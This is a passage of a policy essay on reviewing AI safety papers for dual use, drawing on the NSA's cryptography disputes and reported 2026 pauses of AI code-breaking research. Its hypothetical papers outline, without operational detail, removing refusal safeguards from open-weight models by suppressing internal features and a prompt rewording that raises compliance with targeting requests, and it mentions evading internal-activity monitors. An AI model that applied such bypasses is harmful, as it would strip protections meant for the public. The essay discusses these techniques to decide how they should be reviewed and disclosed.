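In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to products. The State Department treated most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, and the NSA advised on which licences to grant. In 1996 most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the munitions list. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. American companies could therefore sell strong encryption at home but usually only weak encryption abroad.

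In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone conversations but let officials with legal authority recover the key. The chip's algorithm was secret, and nearly all the public comments opposed the proposal. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system and that the government eventually abandoned it.

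*Bernstein v. United States* tested whether the export rules could apply to someone who wanted to publish. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post its source code for other researchers to discuss. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and Patel reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules.

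An appeals court upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no obligation to defend a refusal in court. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding precedent. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules and let people post most encryption source code if they notified officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

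The case is encouraging for AI researchers who want to publish code, but it doesn't settle the matter. Its reasoning is most useful against a licensing system with no deadlines and no appeal. The voluntary 1981 scheme allowed appeals and left the final decision to authors, which may be partly why it caused so little conflict.

### The reported pauses of late 2026

In late 2026 the NSA was again in dispute over cryptographic research, this time at AI companies. Much of what is public comes from unnamed sources. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, sets out the order of the press reports, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes the official statements:

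- **November 30:** The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography.
- **December 2:** The NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that there was no immediate, widespread threat. The NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.
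- **December 3:** The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research because the NSA asked them to.
- **December 5:** OpenAI and Anthropic stated that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They added that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

Reuters published the fullest account on December 6, and The Jerusalem Post ran it the next day as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two unnamed sources said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting customers' ability to use commercial AI to find weaknesses, and demanding a first look at significant findings. The sources also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's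 request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's pause began in October.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported the same day that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei agreed that the government had asked for a pause, but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

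The table compares the proposals that Reuters described with the scheme of the 1980s.

| | Voluntary scheme of the 1980s | Proposals reported on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA sees | Finished papers that authors choose to send | Any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking |
| When it sees them | At the same time as a journal | Before other people |
| Who may do the research | Anyone | Perhaps only people with clearances, for sensitive work |
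| What the public may do | No new limits | Less use of commercial AI to look for weaknesses |
| Whether researchers can refuse | Yes | Unknown |
| Appeal | A committee of five | None reported |

The legal basis is also unknown. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Officials normally require clearances for work on government secrets and have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department could try an export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but none of these reports mentions one.

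It is unclear which research has stopped. On November 30, reportedly weeks into its pause, Anthropic published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Either the pause did not cover that work, or Anthropic had finished it earlier.

The NSA may not need legal powers if the companies agree to its requests. Google and OpenAI have Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic learned in June that the government could shut off access to a model within hours. A company in that position may comply with a request it could lawfully refuse, as Gilmore believed Xerox had done.

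### The arguments over restriction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how companies do such work, who sees the results and when. His remarks are hard to explain unless the government had given OpenAI some kind of instruction. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so his support is weaker evidence than the same view from an independent cryptographer.

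There is a good argument for withholding the details for a while. Anyone who learned to break a common form of encryption could read bank transfers and private messages, including messages they had recorded years before. Replacements exist, but banks, phone makers and governments will need time to install them. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. Keeping the method secret while urging everyone to upgrade follows the usual practice for software flaws.

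A pause in research is harder to justify than a delay in publication. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued on December 7 that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. If American researchers stop looking, weaknesses remain for others to find. People also need to know whether the post-quantum algorithms are sound before depending on them, and AI is now one of the best ways to test them. Because Anthropic's lattice research was public, outside cryptographers could examine it, and they concluded that it did not threaten encryption in use.

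Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that restrictions would work. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes him telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A clearance rule could shut foreign employees out of research they had started themselves. Wheatley also cites estimates that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the American ones, so a long pause might give Chinese companies time to make the same discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported on December 7 that large technology companies and independent experts also thought controls would damage national security.

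The partial secrecy has also had drawbacks. The government announced a problem without naming the affected algorithms, so people guessed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption on the web. Flerov used a similar method in 1942, when he inferred from missing physics papers that something was going on. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. A short official list of affected algorithms, without the method of attack, might have prevented much of this, though attackers would also have learned where to look.

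### A reviewer that makes and breaks codes

The NSA has a conflict of interest in reviewing cryptography because it both protects codes and breaks them. Suppose a mathematician discovers that a widely used cipher is weak. If she publishes, American banks can replace it. If the NSA keeps the discovery secret, it can read the messages of foreign governments that use the same cipher. If she instead invents a strong cipher, publishing it would help the banks, but foreign governments could adopt it too. In both cases the NSA's code-breakers gain from secrecy. According to Wheatley, Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is making the NSA's decisions.

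Both interests shaped the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. IBM designed it, and the NSA recommended changes, some of which appear to have strengthened it against an attack that few outsiders then knew about. But according to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA also asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has 256 times fewer possible values than a 64-bit key, and a 48-bit key has 65,536 times fewer. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". He later explained that the aim was to protect people's privacy from everyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code.

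The NSA kept its reasons secret, so IBM's customers could not easily have told its helpful advice from its harmful advice. An author has the same difficulty when a reviewer gives advice but keeps the reasons secret.

The NSA has sometimes put protection first. It helped the cryptographer Adi Shamir and his colleagues get a secrecy order lifted, and its December 2 warning urged people to abandon encryption that it might have preferred to exploit. Soghoian, one of its sharpest critics, calls it the most useful source of technical information on the 2026 discoveries. He also asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses, a question that nobody without access to classified information can answer.

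Inman changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. If he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect American companies' information.

Researchers aren't neutral either. Hellman admitted that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought instead about how much influence he could have. Researchers gain from publishing much as a code-breaking agency gains from secrecy, so letting researchers alone decide what to publish would not remove the conflict of interest.

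### Would a defence reviewer of AI papers have the same conflict?

Some AI safety papers would present a defence reviewer with much the same conflict that the NSA has over a weak cipher. Suppose researchers discover that a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof makes most image-recognition models miss the vehicle. The defence ministry would want to fix its own models but would also want rival armies to keep using flawed ones. The same conflict would arise over a method of planting false information in a model, or of evading the monitors that track its internal activity.

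The conflict over refusal is different, because the ministry may be a customer for models that refuse less. It could object to a paper on making refusal impossible to remove, even though the method would protect the public from people who misuse open models. It might be too lenient on a paper on making refusal easier to remove, since it could use the method itself.

A ministry could also want to suppress an evaluation showing that a model it already uses marks schools as targets. It would have a respectable reason, since an enemy might exploit the weakness, but it would also want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive had decided the matter. By contrast, a ministry has no obvious interest in a neuron that tracks quotation marks, and its interests in a test of whether models help terrorists make a virus are mostly the same as the public's.

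The NSA at least had the expertise to judge cryptography papers. Wallerstein thought this was unusual, and that officials would find papers in other sciences much harder to assess. VandeHei argues that the NSA is now the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading AI models thoroughly. But AI companies and university groups do much of the best interpretability research, and they can judge most such papers at least as well as a defence agency. This leaves less reason to accept a reviewer with a conflict of interest, except where the judgement depends on secret information about weapons or threats.

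Congress tried to deal with the NSA's conflict in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian computer security standards to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, and made the NSA an adviser. A House report had called the NSA "the wrong agency" for the job. The arrangement did not fully work, because NIST still relied on the NSA's expertise. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST later withdrew the standard. A civilian body that took advice from a defence agency when reviewing AI safety papers could have the same problem, unless it employed enough specialists of its own to know when the advice was wrong.

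## How a dual-use review of AI safety papers would work

In this section, "dual-use" means useful for both benefit and harm. As of 2026, there is no general duty to review AI safety papers for misuse. Some conferences, companies and universities run their own checks, but researchers can avoid most of them by posting a paper online. AI safety researchers therefore have even fewer obligations than cryptographers had in the 1980s, who could choose whether to send their papers to the NSA.

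### Conferences and companies

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, considers ethics in two rounds. Its ordinary reviewers judge papers on technical merit and against a code of ethics, and they can flag a paper for ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, either during two weeks in July or in an emergency period that ran into August. Ethics reviewers point out risks and suggest changes, but only the ordinary programme committee can reject a paper. It rarely does so on ethical grounds, and when it has, it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

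The code's one firm rule about weapons, given in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, excludes research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". For other hazardous work, the conference expects authors to release risky models with safeguards, and to follow the owner's disclosure procedure if they expose a security flaw. Evaluation papers have a separate track, but its reviewers follow the same policies, according to the track's guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026).

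Under the *Research Ethics* rules of ICML, another large conference, papers on weapons should discuss the risks thoughtfully. Papers need not fully address speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. Researchers who study refusal might rely on that exception, although removing a safeguard is hardly a speculative misuse. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, the programme chairs study each flagged paper and may bring in specialists.

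ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which apply to several language-processing conferences, tell ethics reviewers to look for "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This is a weak test for misuse, because a paper on how to get round safeguards is within the norms if researchers routinely publish such papers.

Conference reviewers also see papers late. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints under their own names, so a hazardous method may be online before an ethics reviewer reads about it. Reviewers receive a version without names or acknowledgements, so they usually cannot tell whether a defence ministry paid for the work.

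AI companies can act earlier, but their publication policies often serve purposes other than preventing misuse. Slashdot quotes an April 2025 report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers who spoke to the Financial Times, the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the researchers were right, the company withheld this work for commercial reasons, without judging whether it could be misused.

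Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI companies create review boards from their safety and security teams. Staff would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. A company could set up a board without telling anyone, so outsiders can't easily judge how common they are. The UK's AI Security Institute withholds some of its methods, but like the companies, it only decides whether to release its own work.

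### Germany's university committees

Germany's universities come closer to a general dual-use review. At the end of 2025, more than 120 committees advised over 300 research institutions on the ethics of security-relevant research, according to the *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a 2026 guide from the DFG, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences. Medical ethics committees advise about a third of these institutions.

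The committees deal with "security-relevant" research, meaning work that somebody could misuse to harm people's lives, freedom, property or peaceful coexistence, among other things. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the harm would be considerable. How direct the misuse is depends on the skill, equipment and time a misuser would need. The definition covers every subject, and DFG and Leopoldina give the example of legal scholarship that a government could use to justify human rights violations.

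*Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports on surveys of the committees, which considered at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, about one per committee, and rejected nine outright. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is rare at universities, but they also found that many institutions had not firmly established the review process. The low number of cases could therefore also mean that researchers seldom ask for a review, and the surveys can't show which explanation is correct.

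The committees only give advice. Researchers "should" apply to them before starting a risky project, but can ignore their advice. The committees' procedure has been tested, but Germany does not generally require AI safety papers to be reviewed either.

### The steps of a review

DFG and Leopoldina offer universities a model statute for dual-use review committees, and a review of AI safety papers could follow most of it. Under the statute, researchers apply for review before a project starts, or later if a risk appears. An AI review would also need a fixed check before researchers show a draft to outsiders, because interpretability researchers often don't know at the start what they will find.

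A short form that all authors fill in, whoever employs them, could determine which papers are reviewed. Authors would state whether their work makes a safeguard easier to remove or evade, draws a dangerous ability out of a model, or helps a weapon or surveillance system work better. These questions are about the effects of the work, like the criteria in the American influenza policy. Authors who answer no to every question would finish in a few minutes. Some will answer wrongly, so reviewers should also be able to open a case after a tip, as the German committees can.

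If the authors answer yes to any question, one person does a first screen. The German statute gives the committee's chair two weeks for this, but only a unanimous vote of the committee or of a three-person subcommittee can clear a project at this stage. If anyone disagrees, the project goes to a full review.

For the full review, the statute suggests a committee of at least five people from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. Members who work on the project or have an interest in it must stand aside. A panel for AI papers would also need someone able to run the method and someone who understands the likely misuse, such as a specialist in online crime. The committee has about four weeks and must hear the researchers, who can read the expert opinions with the names removed and submit their own.

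The panel could then work through six questions, most of them adapted from the German guide:

1. What could a reader do with this paper that published work doesn't already allow?
2. How much skill, equipment and time would misuse take?
3. How bad could the harm be, and could anyone limit it afterwards?
4. Who would benefit from publication, and what would they lose without it?
5. What do the authors, their partners and their funders plan to do with the result?
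6. Would a small change to the paper remove most of the risk?

The panel can apply a different outcome to each part of a paper. The table gives the main choices.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The paper gives a misuser little that is new | The harm is permanent if the panel is wrong |
| Delay | Somebody can use the time to repair a flaw | Other people may discover the flaw and exploit it |
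| Redact | The danger is in a detail that most readers don't need | Other researchers cannot fully repeat the work |
| Share with vetted readers | A few people need the detail to check a result or repair a flaw | Copies can leak, and sharing them abroad may require an export licence |
| Withhold | The finding itself is dangerous and milder measures would fail | Nobody outside can check it or build on it |

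DFG and Leopoldina think completely withholding research from publication is justified only in special cases. They decline to set universal red lines because they think committees should judge each project individually. This makes decisions less predictable, but a fixed list would quickly become outdated in AI.

A review panel that shares material only with vetted readers needs a way to vet them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests a method for deciding which users may get hazardous answers from a model. A third party would check that a user has an email address from a recognised institution, and an authorised person there would confirm the affiliation. The panel could check readers the same way. This would keep out most anonymous misusers, but it would show only where a reader works. An employee of a weapons company would pass as easily as a professor,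 so the panel should also ask why readers want the material and require them to agree not to pass it on.

The model statute has no separate appeal and hardly needs one while researchers can ignore the panel's decision, but authors would need an appeal if their employer enforced it. A new panel, including one member the authors choose, could hear the appeal within two weeks. Any delay to publication should end on a fixed date unless the panel renews it, so that a panel can't block a paper indefinitely by failing to act.

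German committees keep minutes, give reasons for any conditions or rejection, attach dissenting opinions and report once a year on their work. An AI panel should also record which details it removed and when it will reconsider them. It should store that record securely because it will contain the hazardous material. Authors can tell readers that they left something out for security reasons. This may draw attention to the omission, but otherwise readers might think the authors were careless.

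### Two invented papers

Two invented papers show how the procedure would work. The first, called the refusal paper, studies three open-weight models whose developers have strengthened them against the known ways of removing refusal. It identifies a small group of internal features that still controls refusal. Suppressing them cuts the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95% to 10% and barely affects the models' other abilities. The draft explains the mechanism, lists the features and links to a program that suppresses them with one command.

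The second, the targeting paper, tests six commercial models on 400 drone and satellite images and reports how often each model marks a tank, an ambulance or a school as a target. The draft includes a rewording of the prompt that raises the share of requests the models accept from 20% to 85%, and a script that turns their answers into training data for a small targeting system.

Suppose first that university researchers with civilian funding wrote both papers. They answer yes on the form, and the chair sends both drafts to a full panel.

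For the refusal paper, the panel finds that people can already remove refusals from older models but not from these three, so publication would give misusers something new. Misuse would take minutes with the program, but a skilled programmer might need a few weeks with only the explanation. Nobody can recall models already downloaded. But one developer tells the panel that it will release a new version in ten weeks and could use the finding to strengthen it.

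The panel advises the authors to give everything to the three developers now, publish the explanation without the program in twelve weeks, and share the list of features only with vetted safety researchers. The authors appeal because readers could not check the explanation without a list. The appeal panel keeps the restriction but suggests publishing the equivalent list for an older model, which people can already strip. One member dissents, arguing that the explanation alone is enough for a skilled programmer. The panel records the dissent and agrees to reconsider the list in a year.

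The panel wants the targeting paper's error rates published because they would help armies, lawmakers and the public decide whether to trust such models. It asks the authors to wait four weeks before naming the models, so that the developers can respond to the rewording. The authors give the rewording to the developers and leave it out of the paper. The panel advises withholding the script altogether, because an armed group could use it to build a targeting system and readers don't need it to check the error rates.

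Suppose employees of a firm that sells targeting software to armies had written the same two papers. The program and the script would be just as useful to someone who copied them, so the panel should remove the same parts. The table shows what would change.

| | University authors | Firm's employees |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of the refusal method | A stranger can strip the three models | The same |
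| Hazard of the targeting method | A stranger can build a targeting system | The same |
| Likely end use | Other researchers and hobbyists, with no particular customer | The firm's own products, and through them its military customers |
| Contract limits | None, under an ordinary civilian grant | A customer may have to approve publication |
| Access to non-public knowledge | Little beyond published work | Customers' requirements and reports of failures in the field |
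| Independence of the employer's reviewers | They have no product to protect, though the university likes publicity | They depend on the sales that the results could affect |

The likely end use is a weak reason to withhold the paper. If the firm wants a model that never refuses a targeting request, it can use the refusal finding whether or not the paper appears, and withholding the paper would deprive the developers of a warning. A panel worried about the firm's plans should therefore ask about them while the project is under way, when it can still suggest conditions. For example, the firm could agree to preserve the model's existing refusals of non-military requests.

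Contract limits could do more harm. A customer with an approval clause might block the error rates, the safest and most useful part of the targeting paper, because they reflect badly on a system it has already bought. The same customer might stop the authors from warning the developers about the refusal features. The first screen should include a check of what the contract allows, so that the panel doesn't spend a month on advice the authors cannot follow.

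The firm's private knowledge affects the targeting paper most. Suppose the 400 images include many vehicles under a particular kind of netting. If university researchers chose them, a reader learns only that commercial models struggle with netting, but if the firm's employees did, an enemy might infer that the firm's own product has failed in the same conditions. The added risk comes from the authors' names, not the method. Someone who knows the product needs to check for this, and an ordinary university panel would have no such person.

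The firm's reviewers would also have a motive to remove the wrong things, because publishing bad error rates could lose the firm a contract and publishing a striking demonstration could win one. Even an honest reviewer would find it hard to convince outsiders that the review was fair, so people from outside the firm should do the full review.

### Should a defence tie trigger a review?

Some people would go further and review every paper whose authors have a defence tie. Existing practice partly supports this. The German guide tells researchers to consider whether their partners or funders create risks, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that the committees already deal with military-linked partners or funders. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026) warned Canadian researchers in July that the end use of work involving defence or autonomous systems may need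 closer review.

A proposal to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, relies more heavily on affiliation. It would set up a research security committee at every university and have a national body list foreign research institutions that pose particular risks as partners in security-relevant research. The list would help a committee notice institutions such as a Chinese military university that uses a harmless-sounding name, but it would not help the committee identify a hazardous paper by authors at an unlisted institution.

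Ties help predict end use, which is the best reason to base the trigger on them. A firm that sells targeting software is much more likely than a history department to use a finding in a weapon. Supporters can also point out that the first screen is light, so a harmless paper would lose little time.

The most serious objection to a trigger based on defence ties is that it would miss hazardous civilian work. The 2024 refusal paper and the ABC-Bench biology tests both had civilian funding. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have defence ties, and four of these are hazardous, compared with 16 of the other 900. A paper with ties is then more than twice as likely to be hazardous, but the trigger would still miss 16 of the 20 hazardous papers.

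Screening papers by content could also take less time. If a full review takes 20 person-hours, reviewing all 100 papers with defence ties would take 2,000 hours. Screening all 1,000 papers for content, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours. If 60 of them then needed a full review, that would add 1,200 hours, for a total of 1,450. The content screen would find more of the hazardous papers than the trigger based on ties, unless it missed at least four-fifths of them.

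Supporters could reply that they want a tie to trigger only the first screen. That screen would take just 25 hours for the 100 papers, so it makes more sense to screen every paper than to single out some authors.

A trigger based on ties would also penalise disclosure, because authors who declared an army grant would face questions that authors who hid one would avoid. Some would start to describe their funding vaguely. A review can reduce this problem by asking a university's grants office, which knows who pays for each project, or a company's legal department, which knows its contracts. Neither has to rely on a junior researcher's judgement about what to declare.

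Review would burden small groups most. A two-person laboratory with one army grant, without a defence contractor's lawyers and compliance staff, might lose a month of work and miss a conference deadline. German committees charge researchers nothing, and some serve several institutions, which spreads the cost. Independent researchers have no institution, so somebody would need to run a review service for them.

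Reviewers' time is also scarce. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-generated manuscripts are already arriving faster than people can review them. Software could do some of the initial screening if it kept the drafts confidential. NeurIPS forbids its reviewers from showing submissions to AI models it has not approved.

Badly chosen triggers waste much of reviewers' time. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, found that most ethics flags on papers at the language-processing conferences came with no justification. They advise reviewers to look at how the authors carried out and applied the research, and not to flag a paper merely because it concerns a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. By the same reasoning, a defence tie alone would not justify a flag.

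A defence tie alone should not be enough to send a paper to a full review. If the tie is material to the paper, the screener should also ask at the first screen what the military party plans to do with the result, whether it can block publication, and whether the usual reviewers are independent of it. A worrying answer could justify a full review even if the method looks harmless. For example, a better image classifier for tractors would pass most content checks, but the panel might want to discuss it if a customer planned to put it in a weapon next month.

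### Who should do the reviewing

Each possible reviewer has an advantage that the others lack.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' institution | Sees the work early, while the authors can still change it | May gain or lose from the result |
| Journal or conference | Can refuse to publish, and doesn't work for the authors' employer | Sees the work late, and often cannot see the authors' ties |
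| Government | Knows secret facts about weapons and threats | May want to use the finding itself |
| Independent panel | Has no stake in the result | Lacks secret knowledge and power over the authors, and depends on whoever funds it |

The authors' institution is best placed to do the first screen, since nobody else reliably knows that the project exists. A university can also do most full reviews if it excludes the authors' close colleagues. A company is less suited to reviewing its own papers, because the people who decide on publication may also have a product to defend. DeepMind's reported handling of unflattering results suggests that this can affect their decisions, and a firm that sells weapons software would face at least as much temptation to protect its product.

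Conferences are better suited to a last check. NeurIPS excludes papers whose primary goal is greater lethality, but the goal can depend on who wrote the paper. University researchers might write a paper on targeting to warn the public, while a firm's employees might write the same paper to improve a product. Reviewers who see only the anonymous text cannot tell the difference. The conference could ask authors to declare material ties in a confidential field that only the ethics chairs would read before the decision. Even then, it would have no power over a preprint that is already online.

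The case for government reviewers depends on their access to secret information. In 2023 the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can evaluate AI for national security risks, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". This is persuasive for a paper that might reveal a weakness in a fielded weapon, but much less so for the refusal paper, because there the panel mostly needs to know how open models work and what people already do with them.

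A defence ministry would often have a conflict of interest like the NSA's over weak ciphers, while a civilian government body would have less of one. AISI, which says it has more than 100 technical staff, could probably judge most interpretability papers well. But it has links with GCHQ and Dstl, and its advisory board includes national security figures. Its place in government may also change. According to the University of Regina's update, the UK abolished AISI's parent department, the science department, in the summer of 2026.

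Government reviewers are most useful for answering narrow questions. A panel could ask them whether the images in the targeting paper reveal a weakness in any system in service, and get a yes or no with as much explanation as secrecy allows. The panel would still weigh the answer against the benefits of publication. A ministry that only wanted to avoid embarrassment could give a false answer, but the answer would be specific enough for a second person with clearance to check.

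Independent panels are the best choice for full reviews when the authors' employer has a stake in the result. The targeting firm could pay into a common fund, and someone outside it would choose the reviewers, so they would not depend on the firm for future work. For cases like the netting, the panel would need some members with security clearance, who may work, or have worked, for the armed forces. The panel should disclose those ties to the authors, for the same reason that authors should disclose theirs to readers.

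## Whether to state defence ties prominently

Authors should disclose a material military tie rather than omit it, but they can either foreground or background it. Foregrounding it means stating it where nearly every reader will see it, such as in the byline, the abstract or the opening of a talk. Backgrounding it means stating it only where few readers look, such as in a note after the conclusion, or describing it in terms that hide its military character.

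Suppose the US Army pays for a study of why image classifiers mistake tractors for tanks. An abstract that ends with "The US Army funded this study" states the tie prominently. The tie is less prominent if the acknowledgements mention it only by thanking "a government partner" or by giving a grant number beginning W911NF, which non-specialists won't recognise as the Army's.

The WMDP benchmark lists Scale AI and RTX BBN Technologies under its title, but readers will recognise the defence tie only if they already know that these companies do defence work. Gururaja's note about military funding is clear, but it is in the acknowledgements, where it is less prominent.

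### What journals and conferences require

The big AI conferences ask for disclosure, mostly at the end of the paper and after reviewers have made their decisions. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires accepted papers to list outside support for the work and any financial relationships from the previous 36 months that people could see as an influence. Authors need not list their primary employer again. An engineer at a targeting-software company can therefore comply without mentioning the company's military customers, because they pay the company and not her. NeurIPS also tells authors, in its 2026 paper template, not to thank funders in the author footnote, one of the most visible places on the first page. The rules don't prohibit naming a funder in the final abstract.

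ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* already requires something close to the confidential declaration that would help ethics chairs. Authors must disclose substantive conflicts when they submit. The programme chairs and the integrity chair can see the disclosure but reviewers can't, although the chairs may share limited details if a reviewer needs them. The paper's final version must include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and funding.

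The most demanding rules came from ACM FAccT. Its *Funding sources disclosure* for the 2023 meeting required authors to describe each funder's role in designing the study, collecting data, interpreting the results, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. Authors also had to report any role played by others at their employer, such as a legal department that cleared the paper. These disclosures would reveal most approval clauses in defence contracts. The guide for the 2027 meeting, ACM FAccT (2026), describes a competing-interests section that authors may include "if applicable", and lists warfare among the subjects that reviewers can flag for ethical concerns.

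FAccT modelled its 2023 rules on those of medical journals. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' standard, *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, calls for the sponsors' names, their role and any restrictions on submitting the work for publication. But journals commonly put this information near the end of the paper. Springer's *Competing Interests* page, for example, calls for a "Declarations" section just before the reference list.

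The main exception is CONSORT, a reporting standard for medical trials, which recommends naming the funder in the abstract. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) cites figures showing that fewer than 20% of abstracts for randomised trials in leading journals did so. Such a recommendation evidently has little effect unless editors enforce it.

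None of these rules deals specifically with military ties, and some fit them badly. For example, the Royal Society's *Authorship and competing interests* counts employment as a competing interest if the employer may gain or lose financially from publication. This could leave out employment by a defence ministry, which might gain a better weapon but no money.

Anonymous review adds a delay. NeurIPS forbids acknowledgements in submissions, and ICML tells authors to leave out grant numbers, so a paper that foregrounds its funder can do so only once it is accepted, or in a separate preprint. (NeurIPS authors must keep a public profile that lists all recent affiliations, including part-time consulting. A curious reader could look there, but this is backgrounding at best.)

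Reviewers may lose little by not being told about a defence tie. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, in which randomly chosen reviewers saw the authors' full conflict declarations. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) reports that reviewers did not take the declarations into account in their recommendations, probably because they had no clear guidance on how to do so. Conference chairs who know about a defence tie would therefore do better to send reviewers a specific question, such as how the authors chose their test images, than to reveal the tie and leave reviewers to work out what it means.

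### The case for foregrounding

The argument for foregrounding has three premises:

1. A material tie affects how a reader should interpret the paper.
2. Readers use the information well.
3. Readers lose more trust if they discover the tie later.

The best argument that ties affect interpretation is that readers cannot see everything that happened during a study. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* mentions withheld data, unpublished negative results and ghostwriting in medicine, all of which a reader would struggle to detect. A contractor's evaluation of a targeting model could have the same problems. For example, the contractor might have tested the model on five image sets and reported only the best three.

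Prominent disclosure of defence ties matters more for evaluations on secret data than for most interpretability work on open models, because outsiders cannot repeat those evaluations. If a contractor's staff report that a neuron in an open model tracks quotation marks, anyone can download the model and check. If they report error rates on images that only their customer holds, readers have to rely on the staff's honesty and competence.

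Disclosing a defence tie can also alert readers to a use that the paper's wording obscures. Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied such wording in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They read 100 computer-vision papers and 100 patents that cited such papers, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved data about people. They also used software to analyse more than 40,000 papers and patents. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

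Many of the documents referred to people only indirectly. They described methods for detecting or tracking "objects", and only a figure or a list of examples showed that the objects included pedestrians. A reader who skimmed such a paper might not think of surveillance.

The study is good evidence that technical language can draw attention away from a use, even when nobody sets out to deceive. But "object" is an ordinary term in computer vision, and methods that track objects often do work on cars and dogs. The study also defined human data broadly, including data about places where people live and work. Kalluri and colleagues studied surveillance, not military ties, and did not test whether funding disclosures would have changed how readers understood the papers. Their findings apply most directly to evaluations of image models and less to interpretability papers on language models, where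 a particular use is harder to name. The lesson for disclosure is that naming a funder is not enough if readers still can't tell what the funder wants the work for.

### Whether readers use disclosures well

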